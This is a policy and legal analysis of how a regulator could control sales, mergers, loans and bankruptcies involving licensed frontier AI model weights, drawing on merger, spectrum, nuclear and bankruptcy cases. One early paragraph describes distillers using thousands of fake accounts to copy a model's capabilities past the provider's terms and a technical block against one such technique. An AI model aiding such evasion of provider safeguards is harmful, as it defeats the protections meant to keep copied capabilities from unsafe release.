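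Suing might not achieve much either. A would usually have to show that it had lost money, but an unfiltered model would mostly harm people who aren't parties to the contract. A court might order B to restore the filter, but only if A was still in business and willing to ask. The regulator couldn't normally enforce a contract it hadn't signed, and A and B could agree to drop the filter clause at any time.

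A software licence gives A a stronger position than an outright sale, because A still owns the model and can withdraw permission if B breaks the terms. A might also be able to stop C, if the law gave A rights in the weights that it could enforce against someone with whom it has no contract. A would have no such rights after an outright sale.

Contracts are weaker still against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Anthropic says distillers often work on an industrial scale through thousands of fake accounts, and warns that others can then release the copied capabilities without adequate safeguards. The people behind the accounts presumably accepted Anthropic's terms under false names, and anyone who later downloads the new model hasn't agreed to those terms at all. Anthropic responded with a technical restriction that stops new accounts on its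 programming interface from editing the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of the model's reasoning, which blocked one known technique.

A possession rule would probably also fail to cover a distilled model, because its weights are not copies of the originals. The regulator could cover it only by requiring a licence to train or run any model with that level of capability.

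## Which AI deals should need consent, and what should the buyer have to show?

A consent rule for frontier models would need a trigger, the event that obliges the parties to apply to the regulator. It could be a change in who owns the licensed company, who actually controls it, or who has the weights. In recent AI deals, these have often not changed together. None of the companies had a frontier licence, so the table assumes that the seller in each deal held one like developer A's.

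| Deal | What passed | Would a share-ownership trigger catch it? | Would a control trigger? | Would a possession trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and xAI (2026) | The whole company, including its models | Yes | Probably not, because Elon Musk controlled both companies | Only if the weights moved to a different company |
| Nvidia and Hugging Face (2026, not yet closed) | The whole company, including its copies of other developers' models | Yes for Hugging Face, no for the developers | Yes for Hugging Face, no for the developers | No, because Hugging Face already had the copies |
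| Microsoft and Inflection (2024) | Nearly all the staff and a right to use the technology | No | Doubtful | Yes, if Microsoft received a copy |
| Nvidia and Groq (2025) | Engineers and a right to use chip technology | No | Doubtful | No, because the deal was about chips |

### SpaceX and xAI

SpaceX signed its agreement to buy xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, on 31 January 2026 and planned to close the deal two days later. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) sets out two mergers. First, a new SpaceX subsidiary merged into xAI's holding company, which survived. The holding company then merged into a second SpaceX subsidiary, which took the name X.AI Holdings LLC. If a licence had named the original holding company, the licence holder would have ceased to exist almost as soon as SpaceX owned it.

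According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), this structure let SpaceX avoid a clause in xAI's debts that could have required early repayment after a change of control. An analyst told Reuters that the clause might not have applied anyway, because it exempted Musk and his affiliates. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its June share offering, describes the merger as one between "entities under common control". SpaceX expected Musk to have about 82 per cent of the votes after the offering. A regulator that checked only who ultimately controlled xAI would have seen no change.

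Deals between companies with the same ultimate owner should need consent too, though usually after a much shorter review. One person can control a company with an excellent security team and another with none, and moving a model between them might be riskier than selling it to a careful outside buyer. Musk said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company, and in July it became SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). A reorganisation like that can replace the staff, the servers and the company legally responsible for a model without changing its ultimate owner.

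### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download models. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, agreed in September 2026 to buy it for $12.93 billion. Nvidia counts more than 3 million models on the site, few of which can be near the frontier. But suppose A had stored its licensed model there. After the sale, A would still own the model and hold the licence, and Hugging Face would still have the same copy on the same servers. But Nvidia could now decide who had access to those servers.

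Requiring a host to have its own licence to store frontier weights would be simpler than making every affected developer apply for consent, which would be excessive because the regulator might receive dozens of applications about one set of servers. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would then be treated as a transfer of control of the host's licence, and the regulator would examine Nvidia once. MLex's *Nvidia to acquire Hugging Face for nearly $13bln* (2026) reports that Nvidia has said it can help improve safety and model evaluation on the platform, and the regulator could ask Nvidia to explain how.

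Such a review would achieve little for a model that anyone can already download, because Nvidia would get nothing the public doesn't already have. It would matter for weights that a developer kept private or shared only with approved users.

### When the buyer takes the staff

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, the start-up behind the chatbot Pi, would have avoided an ownership trigger because Microsoft bought none of Inflection's shares. It hired almost all the staff, including the chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and took a non-exclusive software licence to Inflection's technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft's $650 million Inflection deal could be a ploy* puts the price at $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a waiver of Inflection's legal rights over the hiring.

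The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether Microsoft's hiring of Inflection employees was a merger. Microsoft argued that it had acquired only the ingredients of a business, because the employees had each chosen to resign and Inflection still owned its products and could license them to anyone. But UK law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business". The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) found that Microsoft had in substance acquired Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots. The CMA reasoned that the team is the core of the business because AI technology soon becomes obsolete unless skilled people keep developing it. It added that hiring a team could count as a merger even if the buyer acquired nothing else. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had not considered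 a hiring deal of this kind in practice before.

A safety regulator would have to consider Microsoft as a new holder of Inflection's language model. *FTC investigating Microsoft over Inflection AI deal* (Reevely, 2024) reports that Microsoft used the model in services such as Bing. Microsoft would have needed a copy to run the model on its own servers, so a possession trigger would probably have applied to the deal.

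Inflection itself might have been the bigger worry. It kept its models but lost nearly everyone who had built them, although Microsoft agreed to lend back some of the staff it had hired for a transition period. If Inflection had held a licence with A's five conditions, its shareholders and weights would have stayed the same, but it would have had hardly anyone left to run the filter or test the model. A consent requirement triggered by a change in ownership, control or possession would not have applied.

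The rule therefore needs another trigger for when A loses the team that carries out the licence conditions. A regulator can't reasonably forbid people to change jobs, so this trigger should restrict the model instead of the hiring. If half of A's security and evaluation staff left within three months, for example, A would have to tell the regulator and stop modifying or expanding the model until it had replaced them. If too few people remained to run the filter, A would have to take the model offline.

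Nvidia's deal with the chip start-up Groq shows why price would be a poor test of which deals need consent. Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*, relaying Reuters, describes an agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face* calls it a $20 billion purchase that brought Groq's chief executive to Nvidia. Neither article mentions a frontier model changing hands, yet a $1 billion threshold would have required consent for this deal and not for Inflection's.

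### How long it takes to decide who has control

Control is the hardest of these triggers to apply. UK merger law recognises three levels: material influence over a company's policy, control in practice, and legal control. The law firm Macfarlanes calls the line between the first two "not so bright" in *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry*. The CMA invited comments on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI in December 2023 and took until March 2025 to decide that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation (*Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry*, 2023). Macfarlanes points out that the companies changed important parts of the partnership during those 15 months.

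The FCC's six questions about control would produce similar arguments. A frontier regulator could avoid many of them by listing rights that always require consent to acquire, such as the right to appoint most of A's directors, veto its releases, replace its safety staff or move its model to other servers. It could keep the broader test for arrangements it had not foreseen.

### What merger review examines

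Competition authorities already review some of these deals, but for a different purpose. The CMA first checks whether a merger is big enough to investigate, by turnover or by share of supply. When it reviewed Microsoft's deal with Inflection, it counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's for the share test. This gave the two companies together more than 25 per cent of UK visits to chatbots, with Inflection contributing no more than five percentage points.

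The CMA then asked whether the deal might substantially lessen competition. It read the companies' internal documents and questioned rivals and possible customers. Pi had very few UK users, and competitors could easily copy its features. None of the business customers who had considered Inflection's models thought any feature made them more attractive than established suppliers' models. The CMA cleared the deal.

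All of those findings could be true of a dangerous model. An unpopular chatbot's weights may be very useful to a criminal, and rivals' ability to match its features doesn't show who will guard the weights. Merger review may even be easiest for the least prepared buyer. A bank that has never offered a chatbot has no share of the chatbot market, so its purchase of A's model would remove no competitor. A rival developer with secure servers and experienced evaluators would face much harder questions.

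American reviews also focus on competition. In 2024, companies had to report mergers worth more than $119.5 million to the Federal Trade Commission so that it could decide whether to examine their effect on competition. Reevely reports that the commission was investigating whether Microsoft had structured the Inflection deal to evade competition law. In the Hugging Face case, Justice Department officials have asked whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", according to NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*. The CMA's main concerns about AI partnerships, as listed in Kirkwood's *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (2025), are also about market power and access to what developers need.

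The regulator that wrote the licence conditions should make the safety decision, because a competition authority would need a legal ground to refuse a buyer that was incompetent but no threat to competition. The competition authority could still collect safety information on its merger form and pass it to the regulator, which would save the companies some work.

### What B should have to prove

The tests below are for an asset sale in which B buys A's weights. They are inferences from A's five conditions and from the rules for reactors and pathogens.

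B should identify the exact servers that will store the weights and everyone who will have access to them, including the cloud company's staff. An outside team could then test B's security without putting the model at risk by trying to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights. If the team can copy out 2 terabytes without setting off an alarm, B isn't ready to receive the weights.

B's evaluators could prove their competence by repeating A's latest tests at A's offices and explaining any differences in the results, which would be better evidence than a list of job titles. A regulator could also ask B to offer retention payments to any of A's evaluators it needs. TechRadar's *'The planets aligned'* reports that Nvidia has set aside $1 billion in shares, nearly 8 per cent of the total price, to retain Hugging Face's staff. The licence condition should require a minimum team, because B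 can't force anyone to stay but can replace an employee who leaves.

For the misuse filter, suppose A's version stops 970 of 1,000 dangerous test requests and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones. B's filter should do about as well on both sets, since a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score on the dangerous requests. The regulator would have to keep the test requests secret, or B could train its filter on them. B shouldn't receive the weights until its filter works, so it can't run this test on its own servers. It could install the filter at A's site for a trial instead.

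B's finances also need checking, as xAI's merger with SpaceX illustrates. Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes how xAI, with billions of dollars in debt and little revenue, joined a far stronger company. Investors welcomed the deal, and xAI's bonds rose from 107 to 113.5 cents on the dollar. But Reuters reports that xAI's liabilities stayed in the subsidiary, which helps protect SpaceX from claims against xAI. In such a case, a regulator could not rely on the parent's wealth, because the parent has not promised to cover the subsidiary's liabilities.

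If B sets up a subsidiary to hold A's model, the regulator should therefore ask B for a guarantee. Suppose security and testing cost $30 million a year. A guarantee covering five years, the period the NRC uses for reactors, would be $150 million. Insurance could cover ordinary losses, such as a leak of customers' data. An insurer would probably not cover a catastrophe in full, so a policy shouldn't replace the guarantee.

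Finally, B needs a handover plan that sets out which company runs the filter and reports incidents on each day until B takes over completely. Otherwise each company may assume the other has reported an incident, and neither will report it within the 72 hours. The plan should also cover when A will delete its retained copies and how long A's engineers will be available to answer questions.

A share sale would need only part of this evidence, because A's operations stay in place. The regulator could focus on the guarantee and on B's promises not to cut A's safety budget.

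### What consent would cost

A long review could destroy much of the value the buyer is paying for. Suppose A's model is worth $1 billion today and loses half its value every year as better models appear. In 1998, the NRC estimated that routine cases would take up to eight months. After a review that long, the model would be worth about $630 million (1,000 × 0.5^(8/12)). The real rate could be faster or slower, but the CMA's point about obsolescence suggests that delay would hurt AI companies more than it hurts reactor owners.

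A's staff may also leave during the wait, and B might encourage them to. If buying A required eight months of review and hiring its engineers required none, B could hire the engineers, license A's software and leave A with the weights. A strict rule for purchases could lead to more deals like Inflection's unless it also covered new copies and the loss of key staff.

Small developers would suffer most. A start-up with four months of cash can't wait eight months for a sale, and a buyer that knows this will offer less. Fewer companies would qualify to buy, and those most likely to qualify are the existing frontier developers, so a rule meant to make models safer could leave fewer companies owning them. Investors who expected a poor price on a sale might also put less money into new developers.

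Advance approval of buyers would reduce this problem. A company could show once a year that its security and staff are adequate, then bid for any model up to an agreed level of capability. Registration under the pathogen rules already works partly this way. A new company or a bank could qualify too, which would give a small developer more bidders.

A regulator that can delay a sale can demand something in return for approving it, as EchoStar complained in its dispute with the FCC. A frontier regulator should have to base its conditions on a published list of safety grounds and give written reasons that the companies can challenge in court. It would also need a deadline, because officials could still delay a sale by repeatedly asking for more documents.

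### Deadlines and temporary permission

A deadline is of little use if the regulator can decide when the review period starts. The CMA's formal inquiry into Microsoft and Inflection lasted 50 days, from 16 July to 4 September 2024 (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). But the CMA had sent Microsoft its first request for information on 22 March, more than five months before the decision. Its formal inquiry into the OpenAI partnership began only the day before the inquiry ended. A frontier AI regulator's review period should start when the companies apply, with perhaps ten days for the regulator to identify anything missing.

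The law must also say what happens if the regulator misses the deadline. The American AI Security Act would let a developer deploy its model when the government's time runs out. A similar rule would be tolerable for a share sale, because a court could later order B to sell the shares. It would be a bad rule for an asset sale, because nobody can be sure of getting every copy of the weights back. For asset sales, a missed deadline could instead send the application straight to a judge, who would have to decide within two weeks.

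The regulator could usually decide on internal reorganisations within ten working days. The companies would have to show that the ultimate owner, servers, safety staff and safeguards would stay the same, and the new holder would have to accept every licence condition in writing. xAI's change from one holding company to another might have qualified on those terms. If a later reorganisation moved the model to a different security team, the regulator would review only that change.

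For longer reviews, the regulator could allow B to use the model before it receives the weights. A would keep running the model on its own servers, with its own filter and staff, and B would sell access to customers and collect the revenue. B would lose less money from the delay. If the regulator refused the sale, A could cut off B's access.

This arrangement works only if A still has people to run the model. In a deal like Inflection's, most of them would already work for B. The regulator could grant temporary permission on condition that B lends enough of them back to A, to work under A's direction until the review is over.

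## Does bankruptcy free a buyer or a lender from the licence?

A US bankruptcy court can free the buyer of a failed company's property from that company's old debts, but it can't give the buyer a regulator's licence. Similarly, a loan can give a lender a claim on a licensed asset, or on its value, without any right to operate the asset. No court has had to apply these rules to a frontier model, so any conclusion about developer A is an inference from other cases, mainly about radio frequencies, reactors and DNA data.

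### What a bankruptcy filing stops

A company that can't pay its debts can file under Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code and keep operating while it reorganises or sells its business. Under section 362, the filing triggers an automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing the company, seizing its property or enforcing a lien. (A lien is a lender's claim on a particular asset, which the lender can normally sell if the borrower doesn't pay.) If A filed, its lender couldn't immediately seize the weights.

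Section 362(b)(4) of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code lets a government agency keep enforcing its "police and regulatory power" during the stay, including any judgment "other than a money judgment". A regulator could therefore get and enforce an order that A switch its misuse filter back on, but it couldn't collect a fine while the stay lasted.

Congress meant the exception to be narrow. According to a legislative note reproduced by CustomsMobile, it covers actions to protect public health and safety, but not actions to protect a government's financial interest in the debtor's property. Courts have generally allowed actions that carry out public policy to continue, but not those that advance the government's "pecuniary interest" (Gatti, 2024).

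A dispute in the bankruptcy of Black Diamond Energy of Delaware, an oil and gas well operator, depended on this test. The company had breached reporting and payment duties, and Wyoming's oil and gas regulator wanted to enforce a fine. In November 2024 the bankruptcy court treated the fine as damages for a past wrong and held that the stay applied, according to a case summary from the American Bankruptcy Institute. A federal district court ruled in the same bankruptcy in 2025, and Kotler and Heaton (2026) state the lesson they draw from that ruling in their title, *Stay Doesn’t Shield Debtor from Safety-Driven Enforcement Actions*. The stay might delay a fine for A's late incident report last year, but it should not delay an order to start reporting on time.

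The exception also names one kind of international body, an organisation acting under the Chemical Weapons Convention. ABI recounts that a Senate subcommittee added those words after considering whether a company could file for bankruptcy and use the stay against a weapons inspection team. The exception doesn't name an international AI agency, so unless Congress added one, the agency would probably have to enforce A's licence through a US regulator, which the exception already covers.

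In England, when a company enters administration, the nearest equivalent of Chapter 11, the Insolvency Act 1986 halts legal proceedings against it unless the administrator consents or the court gives permission. The halt has no general exception for regulators, so a regulator that wanted to take A to court might first need that consent or permission.

### The NextWave licences

Section 525(a) of the Bankruptcy Code bars a government from revoking, suspending or refusing to renew a bankrupt company's licence "solely because" the company went bankrupt or hasn't paid a dischargeable debt (one that bankruptcy can cancel). The leading case on this rule began with a radio spectrum auction in 1996.

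Congress had told the FCC to spread licences among many kinds of company, so the FCC reserved two blocks of mobile phone frequencies for small businesses and let the winners pay in instalments over ten years. NextWave, founded the year before, won 63 licences in one block for about $4.74 billion and 27 in the other for about $123 million. It put down $474 million on the larger block, according to vLex's *Supreme Court Docket Report* (2002), and signed promissory notes for the rest. The FCC took a lien on the licences, and under the terms of each licence a failure to pay on time would "result in the automatic cancellation of this authorization".

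NextWave and several other winners then struggled to raise money. The FCC suspended the instalments and offered ways to hand back licences in return for debt relief, but a company that kept its licences still had to pay its full bid. *Lessons From The NextWave Saga* (Rogovin and Citron, 2005) traces what followed. It was written by two former FCC lawyers who say openly that the FCC should have won. The FCC gave companies until 8 June 1998 to choose an option. On that day NextWave filed for bankruptcy instead, and then missed the final deadline for an instalment, 29 October.

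NextWave first tried to get out of most of the debt by arguing that the licences had been worth less than $1 billion by the time the FCC granted them, so its promise to pay $4.74 billion was unfair to its other creditors. The bankruptcy court sided with NextWave, but the federal appeals court in New York held that a bankruptcy court had no power to interfere with the FCC's choice of licence holders. NextWave then offered to pay everything it owed, about $4.3 billion, in one lump sum. The FCC refused, saying that the licences had already been cancelled automatically when NextWave missed its payment. The FCC resold the frequencies in January 2001 for more than $16 billion, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC v. NextWave*.

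That sale explains much of why both sides kept fighting. The asset NextWave was defending had apparently more than tripled in price since its bid, and the government stood to lose that increase, about $11 billion, if NextWave kept it.

A different appeals court, in Washington, then ruled that the cancellation broke section 525, and the Supreme Court agreed by eight votes to one in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc* (2003). The FCC had argued that it cancelled the licences for a regulatory reason, to keep its auctions honest, and so not "solely because" of a debt. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, answered that the motive was irrelevant and that the legal test was what triggered the cancellation, which was a missed payment.

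The Court also rejected the FCC's argument that paying on time was a regulatory condition and therefore not a debt. The Bankruptcy Code defines a debt as liability on a claim, and a claim includes any "right to payment". The Court held that an enforceable duty to pay money is a debt, whatever the government's purpose in imposing it. It also rejected the FCC's argument that this would conflict with the law on spectrum auctions, because Congress had never required the FCC to sell on credit or to cancel a licence after a default.

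Justice Stephen Breyer (2003), dissenting in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*, thought that the majority had read the words of section 525 without considering their purpose. He pointed out that a rule against vehicles in a park doesn't apply to baby strollers. On his reading, Congress wanted to stop governments from punishing people for going bankrupt and to protect the fresh start that bankruptcy offers, so section 525 would apply only if the bankruptcy, or the fact that bankruptcy could cancel the debt, had something to do with the revocation. A car dealer with a lien can take back a car when the buyer stops paying, and Breyer found it odd that the government alone could not do the same with a licence.

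Breyer's complaint about the result is fair, since NextWave for years kept licences it had not paid for. But the statute's text favours the majority, and the FCC caused much of the trouble itself by acting as both regulator and lender. It could have demanded cash, and it later stopped offering instalments.

The case ended in a settlement that the bankruptcy court approved in May 2004. NextWave gave up at least 90 per cent of its spectrum, counting licences it had already sold to the phone company Cingular. Rogovin and Citron put the government's cash recovery at about $1.68 billion. Much of the spectrum had lain unused since 1998, a harm that neither side considered much in its legal arguments.

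### Collecting a debt and enforcing a safety condition

NextWave had broken only the payment condition of its licences. The licences also required it to build a network, but the first deadline was years away when it defaulted. The Supreme Court therefore didn't have to decide what happens when a bankrupt company breaks a condition that has nothing to do with money.

Justice John Paul Stevens (2003), concurring in *FCC v. NextWave Personal Communications Inc*, wrote that if a bankrupt holder can't meet the other conditions of its licence, the regulator may cancel it for reasons that section 525 doesn't cover. Other courts don't have to follow a concurring opinion, but Scalia's test leads to the same conclusion. If only the trigger matters, section 525 doesn't stop a regulator from suspending A's licence because the misuse filter is off, even if A turned it off to save money.

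Under this distinction, a regulator could not revoke A's licence for failing to pay $5 million in annual fees. It could suspend the licence if A moved the weights to an unsecured server, skipped the tests after a modification or stopped reporting incidents. The first conclusion is settled law if a US agency issued the licence and bankruptcy can cancel the fee. The second is a strong inference rather than settled law.

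Conditions that require A to have money are harder. Suppose the licence required A to keep $150 million available for security and testing. If A had to pay that sum to the regulator, it would probably be a debt under the broad definition in NextWave. The regulator would have a better case if A only had to keep the money in its own reserve. Stevens quotes a Senate report under which agencies may still consider a company's "future financial responsibility or ability" and impose minimum capital rules, as long as they treat bankrupt and solvent companies alike. A frontier regulator should therefore write its financial conditions into every licence from the start, because a demand made only after A filed for bankruptcy would look like the discrimination that Congress banned.

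Rogovin and Citron relay another way for an agency to avoid violating section 525, which is to review licence holders periodically on several factors, such as their financial health and their use of the licence. A cancellation after such a review would not rest solely on an unpaid debt. A court might still examine the agency's real motive if it had scheduled the review for the week after a missed payment.

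A bankruptcy court may delay a regulator even when the regulator is in the right. Bloomberg Law's *FiberTower Injunction Raises Fresh Questions About the Interplay Between Telecommunications and Bankruptcy* (2012) reported that a Texas court in 2012 stopped the FCC from ending about 700 licences held by FiberTower, a bankrupt wireless company, until the FCC had finished its own review. Section 525 did not prevent the FCC from ending them, because the dispute was about FiberTower's duty to build. A few months' delay did little harm because the frequencies were unused, but it would be much more serious for a model running without its filter. A frontier regulator would therefore need the power to suspend operation at once and argue about cancelling the licence afterwards.

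### What a free-and-clear sale clears

Section 363 lets a bankrupt company sell property with the court's approval. Under section 363(f), the court can order the sale "free and clear of any interest in such property" if one of five tests is met. Two common tests are whether the holder of the interest consents and whether the price exceeds the total value of the liens. A lien then normally moves from the property to the sale proceeds, so the buyer gets clean title and the lender is paid from that money.

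Congress didn't define "interest", and courts have read the word broadly. In the bankruptcy of the airline TWA, a federal appeals court held in 2003 that the word covered employees' discrimination claims, so American Airlines could buy TWA's assets without taking on those claims. The buyer of A's weights might argue that A's licence conditions are also interests in the weights, and that the sale ended those conditions.

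That argument should fail wherever the law requires the buyer to have its own licence. It is settled that a sale order doesn't excuse a buyer from regulatory law that applies to its own later conduct. A duty to run a filter from now on concerns what the buyer does after the sale, so it isn't a claim left over from A's past. Government lawyers also routinely ask bankruptcy judges to state in the sale order that the buyer remains subject to regulation as the new owner or operator.

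The buyer's argument is much stronger if the five conditions appear only in A's licence and no law requires anyone else to have one, because the buyer would then have no duties to escape. The problem would lie in the licensing law, since the buyer could have bought the same weights from a solvent company with the same result.

A private promise is less likely than the licence to survive bankruptcy. If a bankrupt developer had promised a customer by contract never to sell the model to a military buyer, a court might well let the weights be sold free of that promise and leave the customer with a claim for money.

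### The sale of 23andMe

Bankruptcy courts have more experience with promises about personal data. The best-known recent example is 23andMe, which sold home DNA tests and filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with genetic data from about 15 million customers. Its privacy statement warned customers that their data might be sold in a bankruptcy, but promised that the statement would still apply to the data after a sale.

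Under section 363(b)(1), if a company's privacy policy forbids it to pass personal data to outsiders, the court can approve a sale that departs from the policy only after appointing a consumer privacy ombudsman, considering the circumstances and finding no breach of other law. The ombudsman is an independent adviser who examines how the sale would affect customers' privacy. In 23andMe's case the court appointed Neil Richards, a law professor.

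In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued to block a sale without customers' express consent. They argued that DNA differs from an ordinary customer list because people can't change it after a leak, and it reveals information about relatives who never took a test.

The drug company Regeneron had won the first auction with a bid of $256 million. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit set up by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then won with an offer of $305 million. TTAM agreed to follow the existing privacy policies, to let customers delete their data and to limit later transfers to recipients that accepted the same policies. Although several states still objected, the judge approved the sale on 27 June 2025, and it closed in July.

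The limit on later transfers would be worth copying in a sale of weights. B could promise both A and the bankruptcy court that it will resell the model only to a buyer that takes on the same duties. The court could then enforce the promise if B broke it.

Much of the rest of the 23andMe case doesn't carry over to A. 23andMe's customers could protect themselves by deleting their records, but nobody outside A has a comparable right over its weights. The ombudsman rule would cover A's records of its customers' conversations but probably not the weights, even though the weights might do more harm in the wrong hands. The Bankruptcy Code doesn't require a judge to hear from an AI safety expert before approving a model's sale. A regulator could ask to be heard if it knew about the sale in time.

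### Lenders to reactors and spectrum companies

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *§ 50.81 Creditor regulations*, which date from 1961, consent in advance to any mortgage or other lien on a licensed nuclear reactor, so a lender doesn't have to apply for permission to make the loan. But the lender can use its rights only under "the same requirements and restrictions" that would apply to the licence holder, and it can't take possession of the reactor until the NRC has issued it a licence or transferred the existing one.

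The rule defines "creditor" broadly enough to cover what usually happens after a default. The term includes a receiver appointed by a court for the lender's benefit, anyone who buys the plant at a foreclosure sale, and anyone to whom that buyer transfers it. The NRC's *§ 70.44 Creditor regulations* apply the same terms to nuclear material, which is slightly more like model weights than a power station is because it is easier to move.

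Spectrum lenders have a weaker claim. Until 1992 the FCC did not allow any lien on a broadcast licence, partly because a lender with that much power might compromise the holder's independence. Lawyers then began to separate the licence from the money it could bring in. The leading decision is *In re TerreStar Networks, Inc*, Sean Lane's 2011 ruling in the New York bankruptcy court.

TerreStar, a satellite phone company, borrowed $500 million in 2008 at 15 per cent interest. Its agreement with the lenders excluded the FCC licence from their security to the extent that federal law required, but included all the proceeds of selling it. The offering document warned investors that they might need the FCC's approval to foreclose. TerreStar filed for bankruptcy in October 2010, and by July 2011 it had sold nearly everything, including the licence, to an affiliate of Dish Network for $1.375 billion,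 subject to the FCC's approval of the transfer.

With interest and premiums, the lenders were by then owed about $1.5 billion, more than the whole price. Sprint, another creditor, wanted $104 million for clearing other users off the frequencies TerreStar used. If the lien was valid, the lenders would be paid before Sprint from the money the licence brought in.

Sprint relied on section 552 of the Bankruptcy Code, under which an old lien generally doesn't reach property that a company acquires after filing. It argued that the licence had no value a lender could claim until somebody bought it, and by then TerreStar was already bankrupt. Lane disagreed, reasoning that the lenders had a valid lien on the licence's economic value from before the filing and that the sale only turned that value into cash.

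Sprint also argued that it should be paid before the lenders because the FCC had, in 2000, described sharing the clearing costs as a condition of the satellite companies' licences. Lane declined to give it priority. The FCC had later called the duty an "obligation", and in 2010 it had refused to adopt a rule suspending the licence of a company that didn't pay. A regulator that wants a financial condition to outrank a lender's lien would need to find or obtain a clear legal basis for that, because calling it a condition is not enough.

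In Tracy Broadcasting, a Colorado bankruptcy court had rejected a lien on the economic value of a spectrum licence. In *A Tale of Two Bankruptcies*, written for their law firm's clients, Austin, Gibson and colleagues (2011) explained that ruling and described TerreStar, which allowed such a lien, as the majority view. A federal appeals court reversed the Colorado decisions in 2012, so these liens are now fairly well established, though the Supreme Court has never ruled on them.

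### A's lender and the highest bidder

Suppose a bank has lent A money against A's model weights. Under current law, the bank would have an ordinary commercial lien. If A missed its payments but hadn't filed for bankruptcy, state commercial law would generally let the bank take the weights without going to court, as long as it didn't breach the peace, and sell them on commercially reasonable terms. Export controls aside, it could sell them to almost anyone, without a judge's approval or advance notice to an AI regulator. This lack of oversight is probably a bigger gap than any in the Bankruptcy Code.

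Once A files, the stay stops the bank from enforcing its security unless the court gives permission. The court will usually want the best price for the creditors, and section 363(k) normally lets a secured lender bid the debt it is owed instead of cash. The bank could therefore end up owning the weights without employing anyone who can run the filter. These rules are settled law for secured lending, although no reported case seems to have applied them to a frontier model.

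Now suppose that the law requires a licence to hold or run the weights, and that A owes the bank $450 million. A trading firm with no safety staff offers $500 million for the weights, and Company B, which has a qualified team, offers $420 million. If the trading firm could buy them, the bank would get its $450 million and A's other creditors would share $50 million. If only B can get a licence, the bank gets $420 million, which is $30 million less than it is owed, and the other creditors get nothing from the weights.

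The bank would no doubt complain that the regulator had cost the creditors $80 million. By analogy with TerreStar, though, the bank's lien was only ever worth what a lawful buyer would pay. Section 525 wouldn't help the trading firm either, because the firm isn't the bankrupt company and the regulator would be turning it down for lacking a filter. A court would be unlikely to treat the higher bid as the better one if the regulator would not let the bidder complete the purchase. This is all inference, but it requires no new principle of bankruptcy law.

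A frontier regulator could adopt most of the NRC's rule for creditors. It could consent in advance to liens on weights, so that developers can still get loans, but bar the lender and any foreclosure buyer from receiving the weights before getting a licence. An approved custodian could hold the weights until the lender found a qualified buyer.

For a model, the ban on possession would have to start earlier. A reactor lender possesses nothing until it forecloses, but a lender to A may have asked for a copy of the weights on the day it made the loan. The bank doesn't need a copy to have a lien, since it can normally register its claim by filing a public notice, as TerreStar's lenders did. If it insists on a copy in case A deletes the model, the copy could be encrypted, with an independent custodian keeping the key. The sale order should also require the bank to destroy its copy when the buyer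 takes over, because clearing the lien doesn't delete the copy.

Lenders' strongest argument against such a rule would be the delay. A bankrupt developer may be able to pay for its servers for only a few weeks. If the model loses half its value each year, as assumed earlier, B's $420 million bid would be worth about $297 million after a six-month review (420 × 0.5^0.5). The bank would charge A more interest to cover that risk. If the regulator approved buyers in advance, a lender could check before lending that at least two or three of them might want the model, much as a mortgage lender checks that it could resell the house.

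## Which duties must be performed when the developer has no money left?

A court can decide whether a bankrupt company's remaining money goes first to safety duties or to creditors, but it can't make the company spend money it doesn't have. The leading cases concern waste oil, oil wells, landfill and coal mines. The US and Canadian supreme courts both put safety duties ahead of creditors to some extent. English and Scottish judges have disagreed about whether a liquidator, the person who winds up a failed company, can give up a costly licence.

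### Abandoning hazardous property in the United States

Section 554(a) of the Bankruptcy Code allows a trustee managing a bankrupt company's property to abandon any of it that is a burden to the creditors. The Supreme Court limited that power in *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986).

Quanta Resources processed waste oil at two sites. In June 1981 New Jersey found that Quanta had broken its permit by accepting more than 400,000 gallons of oil contaminated with PCBs, which are highly toxic. Quanta filed for bankruptcy in October, and the state ordered a clean-up the next day. Investigators then found another 70,000 gallons of contaminated oil in leaking containers at the New York site. The trustee couldn't sell that site, which was mortgaged for more than it was worth, so he abandoned it with the bankruptcy court's approval. According to the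 opinion on Justia, he then removed the 24-hour guard and shut down the fire-suppression system. New York cleaned up most of the site, for about $2.5 million.

The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a law reasonably designed to protect the public from "identified hazards". Justice Lewis Powell reasoned that courts had already limited the power to abandon property when Congress wrote it into the Code in 1978, and that Congress presumably kept the limit. One court, for example, had refused to let a trustee leave barges blocking a navigable channel. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, wrote that section 554 contains no such exception and that three scattered cases did not amount to settled law. He thought a warning to the authorities would nearly always be enough, because they could then protect the site themselves.

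Rehnquist's reading fits the words of section 554 better, but a warning would be a poor way to protect model weights. A city can send a guard to an oil depot at short notice, but few regulators could take over the security of a frontier model that quickly if developer A's staff were leaving.

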